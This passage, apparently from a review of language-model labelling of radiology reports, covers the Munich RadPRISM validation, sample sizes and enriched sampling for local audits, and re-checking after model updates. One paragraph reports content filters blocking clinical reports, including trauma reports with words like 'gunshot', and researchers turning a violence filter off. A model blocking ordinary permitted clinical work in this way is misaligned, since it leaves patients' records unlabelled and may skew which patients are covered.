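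Two models can also make the same mistake, and people are a useful check partly because they make different ones. *Who Fails Where?* (2026) compared models with human readers on 49 ultrasound reports. It recommends automatic checks for mechanical errors and human review for items that depend on interpretation.

ChestPheNoT quotes evidence from the report, which lets a reader quickly reject a wrong positive label. Quotations don't help with missed findings, because a labeller gives none for something it overlooked. Explanations can still reveal a pattern in the errors. All seven reports that GPT-4 and GPT-4o misread in the fatty liver study involved fat in one small area, which is a different finding. A hospital could add that exception to its prompt.

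Some reports may get no label. A content filter blocked 12 CT-RATE reports, and Vong and colleagues had to turn off a violence filter because it blocked trauma reports containing words such as "gunshot". A hospital should count its unlabelled reports, since they may come disproportionately from one kind of patient.

### A local check in Munich

Drexel, Fritzsche and colleagues (2026), in *RadPRISM*, used GPT-OSS-120B to label German chest X-ray reports at the Technical University of Munich's hospital, as training data for an image model. The language model ran on the hospital's own computers. The researchers refined its prompt on 100 reports, and three radiology residents then independently corrected its output on 200 others. The researchers drew 134 of these 200 at random and chose the other 66 to cover rare entries, such as feeding tubes and lung fibrosis.

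The median macro-F1 across the labelled items was 0.89 (range 0.71 to 0.99). The lowest scores had different causes. For the mediastinum (the middle of the chest), the model scored between 0.67 and 0.79, depending on which reader it was compared with. The readers also disagreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement. The hospital needs to define the mediastinum label more clearly before it can expect better labels.

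For fractures, macro-F1 was only 0.68 to 0.74, although Cohen's kappa between the model and each reader was 0.87 to 0.97. The published counts show no fracture labelled "ambiguous", one of four possible statuses. If a reader used that status once, the F1 for that status would be 0, and macro-F1, the average over all four, could not exceed 0.75. The low score could therefore come from a few doubtful cases.

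The check could have undercounted the findings the model missed, for two reasons. The residents started from the model's labels, so they could easily have overlooked something it left out. The researchers also appear to have chosen the 66 extra reports by what the model had already extracted, which adds cases it caught but not cases it missed. Even with these, only eight of the 200 reports had an airway device, so the estimate for that label is very uncertain.

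### Planning a local audit

An audit is easiest to plan one finding at a time. To estimate a sensitivity of about 0.95 to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs roughly

n = 1.96² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.05² ≈ 73

reports that truly contain the finding. If the finding occurs in 2% of reports, getting 73 cases takes about 3,650 random reports. At the labelling speeds of the German and Danish projects, reading them would take between 40 and 110 hours. The formula is also slightly optimistic this close to 1. If the labeller finds 69 of the 73 cases, a more accurate method gives an interval of about 0.87 to 0.98.

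Enriched sampling reduces the number of reports people must read by taking more of them from groups likely to contain the finding. In an invented example, a hospital has 10,000 reports and divides those in which the labeller marked the finding absent into two groups, by whether a second model or a broad keyword search flags them.

| Group | Reports | Read | True cases among those read | Each stands for | Estimated true cases |
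|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled present | 240 | 120 | 90 | 2 reports | 180 |
| Labelled absent, but flagged | 300 | 100 | 6 | 3 reports | 18 |
| Labelled absent, not flagged | 9,460 | 473 | 0 | 20 reports | 0 |

Among the reports the hospital read, the labeller found 90 of 96 cases, a sensitivity of 0.94. This estimate is too high because the hospital read half of the first group but only a third of the second and a twentieth of the last. Multiplying each case by the number of reports it represents corrects for this and gives 180 of 198, or 0.91. The audit required reading 693 reports instead of 3,650.

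The last group is the main source of uncertainty. A single missed case in the sample would represent 20 in the whole group and lower the estimated sensitivity to 0.83. Even if the 473 reports read contain no missed cases, the whole group could still contain about 60, which would put sensitivity at 0.70. The hospital can narrow this range by reading more of the unflagged reports or by using a better second search. If it pools reports from several hospitals or languages, it should audit each separately, because an average can hide errors concentrated in one of them.

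After a model update, the hospital can run the new version on the reports it has already audited and compare its labels with the gold labels. Updates can change accuracy noticeably, as Sorin and colleagues found with Gemini. If staff have since used the audited reports to revise the prompt, the hospital needs new ones for a fair test.

After a change of report template, an audit always needs new reports, because the old ones don't contain the new headings or standard phrases. Between audits, the hospital can track the monthly share of reports labelled positive for each finding. The share for pneumonia will rise and fall with the seasons, but a sudden jump when a new template or model version is introduced is a good reason to read the reports.
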